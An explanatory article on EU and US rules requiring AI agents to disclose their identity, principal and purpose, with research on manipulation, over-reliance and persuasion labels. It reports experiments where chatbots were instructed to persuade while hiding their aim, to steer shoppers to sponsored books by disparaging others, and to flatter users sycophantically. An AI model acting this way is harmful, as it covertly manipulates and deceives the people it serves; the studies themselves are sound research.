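# Disclosing and explaining the role of AI agents in decisions: what it does against manipulation and over-trust

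## What people are told about an AI's role, and what it is meant to prevent

Disclosure, in the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), means telling people that an AI system is dealing with them or has helped to decide something about them. Explanation means also giving the reasons for a particular output. Lawmakers in several jurisdictions now require one or both, mainly to prevent deception and manipulation and to stop people from relying on AI more than is warranted. Many of these systems are AI agents, which do more than answer questions. They carry out tasks for someone by taking actions, such as writing to people, booking or buying. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal.

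### Four things a person might learn

Landlords in the United States already use AI to deal with tenants. Bisaha (2026), in *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters*, reported for NPR on Brian Pace, a tenant of about ten years at Park La Brea, a Los Angeles complex of more than 4,000 flats. Pace received a text from "Liv", which introduced itself as the Park La Brea AI and said it was there to serve him. He asked whether it was a scam. After that, Liv was the first to answer his repair requests, by text and by phone, and on calls he could hear what sounded like a call centre in the background. When water came through his ceiling, Liv said it would transfer him to maintenance but hung up, and he had to keep trying until he reached a human. When the hallway flooded, he texted a photo and a crew arrived an hour later.

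In Bisaha's account, Liv handles only requests from existing tenants. Suppose the landlord also had the agent phone people who apply for a flat, question them and give each application a risk score. An applicant might then learn any of four things.

She might get an identity notice, which is a statement that the caller is an AI. Pace got one in Liv's first text.

She might receive a purpose notice, which explains what the landlord has set the AI to achieve, and for whom. Liv's offer to serve Pace resembles one, but it leaves out the principal, who is the landlord. An applicant who hears only that an AI assistant is calling about her application cannot tell whether the call will help her complete the form or draw out facts that lower her score. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (2021) made an early proposal of this kind. The paper recommended that chatbots, when asked if they are human, clearly confirm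 that they are not, name whoever made them, and state their purpose. The maker's name is less useful here, because the company that built the agent is not the landlord who uses it, and the applicant needs to know about the landlord's interests.

An account of the AI's role would explain what part its score played in the decision. That part can vary widely in tenant screening, the checking of applicants' records for landlords. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Digital Denials*, screening reports often include a score or a recommendation, and in some cases the landlord receives nothing else. A landlord could truthfully say "we used an automated score" whether they read the whole file and glanced at the score or saw only the score.

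Finally, she might receive an explanation of why the system gave her application that score. The landlord may be partly responsible, because a report can contain a score or recommendation based on criteria that the landlord selected, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *What is a tenant screening report?*. The score may also reflect a record that means less than it seems to. Landlords often file for eviction to collect late rent, and *Which Information Matters?* (So, 2022) cites a figure that only 5.5% of the eviction cases filed in Washington, DC, in 2018 ended in an actual eviction. An applicant with a dismissed filing on her record has a good answer to a bad score, but only if she knows that the filing caused it.

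A landlord can give any of these without the others. Pace knew from the first message that he was dealing with an AI, but he couldn't tell from this whether a request would reach a person.

### The person who decides and the person affected

In tenant screening, an explanation of an AI's score can go to the landlord or to the applicant. The landlord needs it before deciding, to judge whether to follow the score, and the applicant needs it afterwards, to correct an error or contest a refusal. In the United States, landlords get most of the information. According to So, they do not have to reveal their exact reason for a rejection, and they often just tell applicants they chose someone better qualified.

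Information given to the landlord protects the applicant only if the landlord has a reason to use it. A landlord who follows a wrongly high risk score usually loses little, because someone else will take the flat. One landlord in So's research wrote that going through an eviction was "time consuming and not worth the risk". Nearly half of the landlords whose written comments So analysed had a blanket policy of rejecting or penalising applicants with eviction records.

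Sometimes the person making a decision is also the one affected by it, as when an AI agent persuades a tenant to renew her lease. Her main risk is manipulation, while the main risk for the landlord using a score is over-reliance.

### Manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing a person's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying. Manipulation therefore differs from persuading people with reasons and from coercing them by taking away their other options, both of which people usually notice. Disclosure looks like the natural remedy for manipulation of this kind.

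Other philosophers find the definition too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, sorts most accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It also points out that people commonly call guilt trips, peer pressure and nagging manipulative even though they are hard to miss, which is a problem for definitions that require secrecy. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who lays an obvious guilt trip has usually tried to hide the tactic and failed. That is plausible for guilt trips but rather strained for nagging, which hardly depends on going unnoticed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats covertness as a common feature of manipulation that is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Another option is to require only that the intention be hidden, since a person may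 see that someone is trying to influence her and still not know what he is after.

A usable definition has to cover both kinds of case. Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its purpose or by bypassing a person's judgement; persuasion is the wider term for changing minds or choices by any means. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws nearly the same distinction in its discussion of manipulation by language models. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, argue that covert influence is objectionable because it conceals its purpose, which a label that only identifies the machine does not reveal. A notice that states the purpose addresses this directly. It does less against pressure, since a tenant who knows that the landlord's agent is playing on her conscience may still feel guilty.

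It is also less clear whose purpose a notice should describe when an AI system is involved. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes four axes for the concept (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and defines a system as having an incentive towards a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. A recommender system, for example, could have an incentive to make its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged. The incentive does not prove that the system acts on it. Still, a landlord could honestly describe the task he gave an agent and leave out a tendency the agent had picked up in training.

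### Trust and reliance

People can over-rely on an AI system even when no one is manipulating them. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes over-reliance as the habit of accepting an AI system's recommended decisions even when they are wrong. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, rejecting the system's output when it is right.

Reliance here means acting on an AI's output, whereas trust is an attitude, and one can change without the other. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Howard and colleagues on judging whether two photographs show the same person. Participants trusted the AI's judgement more than another human's, but they performed about equally well with either. A questionnaire about trust would therefore be a poor way to predict how people use an AI's output.

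Manipulation and over-trust call for different information. Someone facing a manipulative agent needs to know its goal, and learning how accurate it is may not help her. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instructed a chatbot to argue for a policy with facts and evidence and to hide its persuasive goal. They told participants that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, but only one group saw the chatbot's instructions. The other participants could have checked every fact without learning that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them and to hide that aim. The landlord, by contrast, bought the score for his own use and knows its purpose, but he needs to be told that this particular score rests on a dismissed court case. One failure can also lead to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of manipulative tactics includes making a person doubt her own judgement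 so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice.

Experimenters can measure over-reliance only in cases where they know the right answer. In the invented example below, an AI advises on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right in 80. The same person makes these decisions with and without an explanation of the AI's advice. Because there are only two possible answers, a person who rejects wrong advice always chooses the right answer.

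| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases): person follows it | 76 | 79 |
| AI right: person rejects it | 4 | 1 |
| AI wrong (20 cases): person follows it | 16 | 19 |
| AI wrong: person rejects and corrects it | 4 | 1 |
| Under-reliance | 4 of 80 = 5% | 1 of 80 = 1.25% |
| Over-reliance | 16 of 20 = 80% | 19 of 20 = 95% |
| Correct final decisions | 76 + 4 = 80 | 79 + 1 = 80 |

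With the explanation, the person follows the AI in 98 cases out of 100 instead of 92, and catches one of its 20 errors instead of four. Accuracy stays at 80 in both columns, so an evaluator who looked only at that row would wrongly conclude that the explanation made no difference. If the 20 errors were high risk scores for reliable applicants, three more people would lose a flat. Three more correct decisions elsewhere would offset this for the landlord, but not for those applicants. The AI alone would also have scored 80, so the person adds nothing to accuracy in either column.

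The more accurate the AI, the less a participant's average score reveals about over-reliance. In the experiments of Kokje and colleagues, the AI was right in 92.5% of cases, with three errors in each block of 40 pairs of faces. A participant who followed all its advice without looking at the faces would have scored 92.5%, with an over-reliance of 100%. Reducing over-reliance does not necessarily improve overall performance. Kokje and colleagues also tested holding the advice back until participants asked for it, or showing it only when it contradicted their first answer. They concluded that such delays could reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, and overall performance did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the advice immediately.

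The table has a weakness too, because it counts a person as over-relying whenever she gives the same wrong answer as the AI, even though she might have made that mistake without it. Experimenters can tell over-reliance from her own mistakes by asking for her answer before showing her the AI's, as Kokje and colleagues did in the last of their three experiments.

In an online experiment by So, 209 landlords, most of them with ten units or fewer, each judged 25 simulated screening reports, making 5,225 decisions in all. Some reports only flagged that an applicant had a criminal or eviction record, some gave its details, and some displayed a risk score of low, mid or high with the details behind a link. Because the applicants were invented, the decisions could not be scored as right or wrong, so the experiment measured how much each format changed them. Compared with a bare flag, a displayed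 score cut the odds of acceptance by a further 65% for mid-risk records and a further 86% for high-risk ones. Details without a score cut the odds by a further 65% for high-risk records but made no statistically significant difference for mid-risk ones, a group that included dismissed and settled eviction cases. From this, So concluded that the landlords relied more on the score than on the details. However, landlords in the score condition had to click to see any details, and part of the effect may come from that extra step.

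### Measuring persuasion

Researchers measure persuasion by recording a person's attitude before and after an exchange, often on a scale from 0 to 100, or by recording what the person chooses afterward. A non-significant result only fails to show a difference between two groups, while an equivalence test can show that any difference is smaller than a limit the researchers set in advance.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used such a test to compare people who saw a prominent AI label while talking to their persuasive chatbot with people who saw none. They had set the limit at 3.7 points in either direction. The estimated difference in persuasion was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. Because the whole interval was inside the limit, they could conclude that any effect of the label was small.

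So's result for mid-risk records does not show whether landlords used the details they were given. Landlords who saw details did not differ significantly from those who saw only a flag, which So took to mean that they had ignored the details. But the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.209 to 1.472, so the data are compatible with details cutting the odds of acceptance by almost four-fifths or raising them by almost half.

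### The assumption behind disclosure

Duties to disclose and explain rest on the assumption that people who know what part an AI is playing will adjust their trust in it and act accordingly. Susser and colleagues make a philosophical version of this argument. They say that once a person learns that someone is trying to influence her, that knowledge becomes a regular part of how she decides, and she can allow for it. On their definition, manipulation stops as soon as she understands what is going on, even if the influence on her is as strong as before. Whether the knowledge protects her can therefore be judged only from her later attitudes and choices.

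Earlier face-matching experiments reviewed by Kokje and colleagues only partly support the assumption. In 2024, Kokje and co-workers quoted different accuracy rates for an AI whose real accuracy never changed, and participants followed it more when the quoted rate was higher. Information can evidently change how much people rely on an AI, even when the facts do not justify the change. But in 2018, Fysh and Bindemann found that participants used an AI's judgements in their own decisions even after being told to ignore them. For disclosure to protect people, it has to make them warier of wrong outputs and of agents working against them, while they continue to accept sound help.

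## The duty to say that an AI is present

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has given people a general right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Providers must design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are interacting with an AI.

A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a European landlord bought a chatbot like Liv from a software company, the company would be the provider, the landlord would be a deployer, and Article 50(1) would bind only the company. The landlord would also become a provider if he changed the system, for instance by training it on new data, and then ran it under his own name.

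Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). They are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. On 20 July 2026 the Commission approved only their content. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would be formally adopted once all the translations were ready, and would apply only from then. The Commission has evidently adopted them since, because the translations were on its website by 5 November and InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026) gives the reference for their publication in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November. By then companies had been under the duty for more than three months.

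The European Commission's guidelines list impersonation, deception, manipulation at scale and fraud among the risks that the Act's transparency rules should reduce (paragraph 9). They add that people should be able to make informed decisions about a system's outputs, avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust (paragraph 28). An identity notice addresses impersonation directly, because it corrects a false belief about who is there. It addresses over-reliance less directly, because it doesn't tell people how often the AI is wrong. It can reduce over-reliance only among people who already know that such systems make mistakes and check the answers for that reason.

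### Four conditions

The duty applies only if a system meets four conditions, which the European Commission explains as follows:

1. It is an AI system. Out-of-office emails and quick replies that follow fixed rules do not count.
2. Its provider intends it to interact, which means a two-way exchange in which each side can respond to the other. Either side may start, and a single question with a single reply is enough. A face-recognition gate that only collects data does not interact in this sense, and neither does a spam filter.
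3. The interaction is direct. The system itself communicates with the person, usually in real time or close to it, and no human stands between them.
4. The other party is a natural person, meaning a human being. Exchanges between one machine and another fall outside the duty if nobody is meant to see the output.

Providers will probably find the third condition the easiest to exploit. When customer service staff use AI to help write their replies, the customer is dealing with the staff, so Article 50(1) does not apply. To keep companies from stretching this exception, the Commission says that the duty remains even if a human could step in or review the output. Where a service mixes human and AI replies, the provider must disclose the AI ones unless humans have properly reviewed and sent them as the customer's main contact. The Commission does not say how closely an employee must read a draft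 for the review to be proper, so customers could receive AI-written replies without notice from an employee who only glances at each one before sending it.

### The exceptions

A provider can leave out the notice if the AI's presence is obvious to a person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The European Commission takes this standard from consumer law, where courts ask what an average consumer would understand. The provider has to work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target market, and judge what an average member of that audience would notice. It must be able to demonstrate that its judgment is right.

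The Commission thinks the exception should cover only cases with "almost no doubt left" that a person is dealing with an AI. General awareness of chatbots is not enough, because people may know that they exist and still fail to recognise one. The Commission's examples include a coding assistant available only to professional developers, an internal assistant for trained staff and a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game. A helpdesk chatbot does not qualify if users may take its replies for human ones. El Español's *Etiquetar la IA* (2026), a practitioner's guide for technology companies, points out that such chatbots are the most common kind of system.

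The guidelines are stricter still for products open to the general public. A provider cannot rely on the exception if the audience includes children, elderly people, people with disabilities or people who know little about AI, and the interaction is less obvious to them. Almost every consumer product has such users, so a literal reading would limit the exception more or less to professional tools. Yet the Commission's own examples also include AI built into home appliances, which children and elderly people use too. Providers of consumer products therefore can't tell exactly where the exception ends. Since a notice takes only a line of text, most would be wise to give one anyway.

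The other exception lets providers omit the notice for systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting criminal offences, such as an AI agent working undercover online. Public authorities other than the police can also rely on it. The authorising law does not have to name the particular AI system, but it must specify the purposes and circumstances of use and include safeguards for other people's rights. The exception does not cover systems that the public uses to report crimes, so a witness who gives a statement to a police chatbot must be told that it is an AI.

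The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so an experimenter can still test whether people recognise an AI voice without first telling them they are hearing one.

### Wording and timing

Article 50(5) requires the notice to be clear and distinguishable, to meet accessibility rules, and to reach the person no later than the first interaction. According to the European Commission, this means each new person's first interaction and, at a minimum, the start of each session. Providers can choose the form, such as the message "You are interacting with an AI system" at the start of a chat, a label at the top of an email, or a spoken notice at the start of a call. A distinctive tone may help blind users, but it is not enough on its own.

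Paragraph 38 of the guidelines lists notices that are insufficient on their own:

- a statement in the terms and conditions, in the documentation or behind a link;
- a watermark or metadata that people cannot perceive during the conversation;
- an ambiguous word such as "assistant", or a human-like presentation that may mislead people;
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI", which leaves open which part of the site is meant;
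- a purely technical description such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models), which does not explain what the user is dealing with.

By this standard, the text in which Liv introduced itself as the Park La Brea AI would probably count as an identity notice, but the same text signed "Liv, your assistant" would not.

In paragraph 39, the Commission warns that people can become so used to notices that they stop seeing them ("banner blindness"). It therefore considers one prominent notice before the first interaction enough in most cases. Paragraph 40 lists contexts in which reminders are likely to be necessary, including conversations with vulnerable people, AI companions to which users may become attached, and situations in which people need to stay aware of an agent's actions and keep control over them. The list also includes financial advice, insurance, legal help, health advice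 and complaints handling, because the risk of misleading people is higher there. This covers a good deal of ordinary customer service, so reminders may be needed more often than the general rule implies. The Commission sets no interval and leaves each provider to decide how many reminders its users will still notice.

A provider must also design the system to disclose that it is an AI when someone asks what it is or when the conversation suggests that they are confused about it. This goes further than the recommendation in *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* because it also covers people who are mistaken but don't ask.

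### Naming the principal

Article 50(1) covers only the fact that the other party is an AI. In paragraph 31, the European Commission adds that an agent must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission's reason is that the agent exercises delegated authority and somebody has to be accountable for the consequences. The law firm Jones Walker, in *Label Me This* (2026), calls this more an accountability rule than a transparency rule. In its view, someone who negotiates with an agent needs to know whom the result will bind more than she needs to know that the agent is software.

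Naming the party an agent works for also helps against manipulation, because it gives people part of the information that a notice of the agent's purpose would. An applicant who hears that an agent is calling for the landlord can suspect that it is not working for her, though she still does not learn what the landlord wants from the call.

This part of the guidelines is on weaker legal ground than the identity notice. A provider could argue that Article 50(1) does not mention a principal, and that non-binding guidelines cannot add a requirement to name one. The Commission itself is inconsistent. Its question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, explains the duty for chatbots and agents without mentioning the principal, so a company relying on it would not know it had to name one. Until the Court of Justice rules on the point, cautious providers will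 follow paragraph 31 and others may not.

The duty is also difficult to meet in practice because it falls on the provider, who sells the same agent to thousands of customers and cannot know whom each copy will represent. The agent has to get the name of whoever it represents from the person who sets it up and include it in its messages. A name in an email also proves little, since a fraudster's agent can claim to represent anyone. The European Commission suggests that agents should, as far as feasible, disclose their identity in a way that others can verify, and it mentions the EU's digital identity wallets as a way to store proof of who an agent is and what it is allowed to do.

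Providers often cannot predict whether an agent will interact with a human. When they cannot, the Commission wants them to build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to reach a person, including someone acting for a company. The agent should also disclose itself to its own user at every new interaction and at key steps such as asking for authorisation or reporting back, including when it has relied on the output of other AI agents. The user presumably knows she is using an AI, but when it asks her to approve a payment, she may not know how much of the information behind the request came from other agents.

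### Three cases

The table applies the tests to a shop's helpdesk chatbot, an agent that emails a restaurant to make a reservation, and a tool that scores applicants for a flat.

| | Helpdesk chatbot | Booking agent | Scoring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended to interact? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Directly? | Yes | Yes, it sends the emails itself | No, the landlord reads the score |
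| With a natural person? | Yes | Yes, if staff read the email | No, it never contacts the applicant |
| Obvious? | No | No | Does not arise |
| Notice under Article 50(1) | At the start of the chat | In the first email, with the diner's name | None |

If a customer asks a helpdesk chatbot about a missing parcel, a clear statement at the start of the chat that it is an AI is enough. If the conversation turns into a complaint about a refund, the provider will probably need to remind the customer, because complaints handling is on the Commission's list. If an employee takes over and writes the replies with AI help, the duty does not apply while the employee is really the one answering.

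The duty applies even when the booking agent emails a restaurant employee who never chose to use it, because an AI can start the interaction and the employee is a natural person, although she answers for a business. The email should state that an AI wrote it on the diner's behalf. The diner has no deployer's duties under the Act because she is using the agent for purely personal purposes. If she could tell the agent to leave the statement out, nothing in Article 50 would stop her, so whether the restaurant is told depends on how the provider has built the agent. If another AI agent handles the restaurant's bookings and no human reads the exchange, no notice is required.

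The scoring tool reads an application, produces a number for the landlord and has no contact with the applicant. The Commission lists such back-end decision support, whose user sees the output but cannot interact with the system, as an example of what falls outside Article 50(1). Yet the tool may matter far more to the person affected than the other two systems. An applicant with a wrongly high risk score may lose a home, whereas a customer who mistakes a chatbot for a human while tracing a parcel has usually lost nothing. Any right to be told about the score must come from other rules, such as Article 26(11), which separately requires that people be informed when a high-risk AI system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

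A landlord could also combine two of these systems, using one agent to question applicants by phone and a separate tool to score their answers. The agent would have to say that it is an AI and, on the Commission's reading, that it is calling for the landlord, but Article 50(1) would not require it to mention the score. The applicant would be told truthfully about the AI on the phone and might reasonably assume that no other AI was involved.

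### Penalties and enforcement

A provider that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000.

National market surveillance authorities, which also enforce product safety rules, do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office has a limited role, mainly for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Authorities can act on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can lodge a complaint. The Act has no transition period for identity notices, so chatbots already on the market had to comply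 on 2 August 2026. A delay until 2 December for older systems covered only the machine-readable marking of AI-generated content.

Jones Walker, writing on 2 December 2026, sets out the possible fines but reports no case in which an authority has imposed one. This is weak evidence that enforcement has not begun, since a national authority may be investigating a company without having announced it. The firm also objects that the people behind impersonation and fraud are the least likely to label anything. Authorities can fine a company that sells helpdesk software because it has a known address and turnover, but a fraudster who runs a voice agent from an unknown location is harder to fine and is already breaking more serious laws.

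### Washington and California

Washington State has enacted a much narrower duty. House Bill 2225 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers only "companion" chatbots. *Washington State Enacts First-of-Its-Kind Chatbot Disclosure Law* (Buckley, 2026) describes these as AI systems that simulate human responses and can sustain a relationship with a user over several interactions. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human at the start of each interaction and every three hours during it. For minors, the interval is one hour (Hunton, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*). Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks (Mayer Brown, 2026).

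This law would not apply to any of the three cases above. It exempts bots that a business uses only for its operations, the restaurant has no continuing relationship with the booking agent, and the scoring tool does not converse with anyone. Washington's lawmakers focused on users who may grow attached to a chatbot. For these users, they set a fixed interval between reminders, whereas the EU guidelines leave the timing to the provider. But the interval is so long that an adult who talks to a companion chatbot for an hour every evening will see the notice at the start of each conversation and never receive a reminder.

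Washington also relies less on public authorities. Consumers can themselves sue operators and recover actual damages, which a court may triple up to a limit of $25,000, according to Buckley. Someone who was only misled about whether she was talking to an AI may find it hard to prove financial loss, so the right to sue could matter less in practice than it seems to.

California already has a law on companion chatbots, but it differs from Washington's on when a notice is due. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns businesses that comply with the Californian law not to assume that they comply with the newer ones. In California, the operator owes a general notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. The EU has a similar exception for obvious cases, but a provider there owes the notice unless it can show that the AI's presence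 is obvious. Washington has no "reasonable person" test, so from January an operator will have to give the general notice there even if its companion is plainly artificial.

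## What notices of identity and purpose do to an AI's influence

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether identity notices make people harder to persuade, in the week before the EU's duty to give such notices took effect. Between 26 and 31 July 2026, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom each discussed a policy with the same persuasive chatbot. One group saw no notice, another saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, and a third saw a notice that also gave the chatbot's purpose and instructions. The identity notice alone made practically no difference to how far people's views moved, but adding the purpose and instructions roughly halved the movement.

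### One chatbot, three notices

Participants rated a policy on three sliders from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted two to six rounds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their 60 policies from an earlier British experiment and favoured those on which AI had been most persuasive, so that there would be an effect for a notice to reduce. Their results therefore apply to policies on which people are fairly open to persuasion. The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adjust its arguments to the notice.

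Both notices appeared on a card that participants had to look at for at least ten seconds, and then as a banner above and below the chat. The identity card stated that the conversation partner was an AI chatbot, not a person. The purpose card added that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion" and named the position it would argue for. The card also described the chatbot's method and quoted its instructions, including the order to hide its aim.

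Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, by 13.1 with the identity notice and by 6.3 with the purpose notice. The difference between the first two figures almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for people's initial support, which was about 1.7 points lower in the identity-notice group and so left slightly more room to move. The researchers had set a limit of 3.7 points for their equivalence test, but the result would also have supported a limit of 2.1 points, about a sixth of the chatbot's total effect. The same kind of test showed that the identity notice had little or no effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

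The purpose notice lowered persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the identity notice, with a 95% interval from 4.4 to 9.3. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies, although the statistical method pulls each policy's estimate towards the average, which makes such agreement more likely. People who saw the purpose notice also argued back more. In the chat, 15.5% of them used a phrase that openly disagreed, such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice. They found the conversation more manipulative and the chatbot colder, but they were not significantly angrier.

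The participants who saw a notice didn't break off the conversation either, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group without one. But everyone had to complete two rounds. In a real campaign, people could ignore the chatbot altogether, and the experiment didn't measure how many would do so after reading its purpose.

The full purpose notice told people that the chatbot was meant to change their minds, and how, but the chatbot still had half its effect. Part of the reason is that only 79.1% of the people who saw the notice could recall it correctly afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the notice reduced the effect by 8.6 points among people who took it in, which would still leave the chatbot with about a third of its effect.

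### Why the identity notice did so little

The simplest explanation is that almost all participants already knew they were talking to an AI. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked them who they had talked with, 98–99% in every group said an AI chatbot, including 98% of those who had seen no notice. Almost 30% of the people without a notice mistakenly remembered seeing one. Of those who saw the identity notice, 97.8% recalled it, so few had overlooked it. The result therefore does not establish how a notice affects people who would otherwise take the AI for a human.

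*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. In the study, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Of the people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. The AI label therefore gave many readers new information, and 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96.

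That interval suggests any effect was small, but the label was unusual. It credited the message to an "expert AI model", and the word "expert" may have offset any distrust of AI. The data are from 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

The evidence on conversations is divided. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another poorly founded belief that they held. They described the chatbot to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two descriptions. But the researchers never told anyone that the expert was human, and only 45% of the expert group clearly referred to a human in their closing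 comments, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a bolder deception and did find a difference. They told some participants that they would debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with an AI, and others that they would debate a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, but everyone debated the same chatbot. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew it was an AI, and by 5.88 points more among those who believed it was human. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to be less defensive with a machine, but participants saw the supposed human as more neutral.

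This finding may overstate the difference between the groups, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. These people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but they may have been more sceptical by temperament and therefore harder to persuade. If so, excluding them removed sceptics from one group but not the other. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the human label mattered in their experiment because health is a more personal subject and because people have grown warier of chatbots, but they did not test either explanation.

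Labels have clearer effects on images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied, compared with no label, by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. A likely reason is that a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, so learning that an AI made the picture removes the reason to believe it. In an argument, however, a true statistic supports a policy equally well whether a person or an AI looked it up. Gallegos and colleagues make a similar point about fact-based messages and expect that labels might matter more if AI persuasion became more personal in style.

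### Sponsored books

Companies already pay to influence chatbot users' purchases. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue from them within six weeks.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied 2,012 American e-book readers. Each chose one book from a catalogue of almost 5,500 and expected to receive it. Some used a search engine and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The software randomly picked one in five books as sponsored, so readers who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

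| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

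Participants named any books they thought were promoted, and the detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

The warning and labels together lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a drop of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Salvi and colleagues planned their groups to detect a difference of about 10 points and could easily have missed a smaller one. They also recruited the people who saw no labels in January and those who saw them in February, so participants were not randomly assigned to see labels. The experiment therefore does not establish that labels are useless, as an equivalence test might have, but more than half of the participants who saw the labels still chose a sponsored book.

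Only 22.3% of people who talked to the unlabelled persuading chatbot reported any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured. The score of 35.1% with labels is oddly low, given that the researchers had told these participants about the promotion. It may understate what they knew, because the survey asked about bias or steering, and a shopper may not think of openly labelled promotion as either.

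Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice, and their debriefing offers some support for this. Participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar, and they chose again after learning which books had been sponsored and what the chatbot had been trying to do. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuading chatbot. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels, which suggests that they learned something new from the debriefing.

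Salvi and colleagues compared how the chatbots described sponsored and unsponsored books. Caveats and warnings about the unsponsored books were the best predictor that a shopper would choose a sponsored one, followed by flat, perfunctory descriptions of the unsponsored books. This is a correlation, since the chatbots chose their own tactics. If the effect is real, a "Sponsored" label is in the wrong place, because it warns shoppers about praise for the sponsored book but not about caveats or flat descriptions of the others. Some chatbots also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

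### Warnings about flattery

People usually welcome flattery, so it is hard to warn them against it. An AI is sycophantic if it agrees with its users and flatters them even when they are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner, and a second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth also read that this harms relationships and well-being.

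The plain AI banner changed nothing the researchers measured. The two warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its performance by 0.11. They also made the chatbot seem less objective and people less inclined to use it again. But they had little or no effect on how convinced participants were that they had been in the right, or on how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

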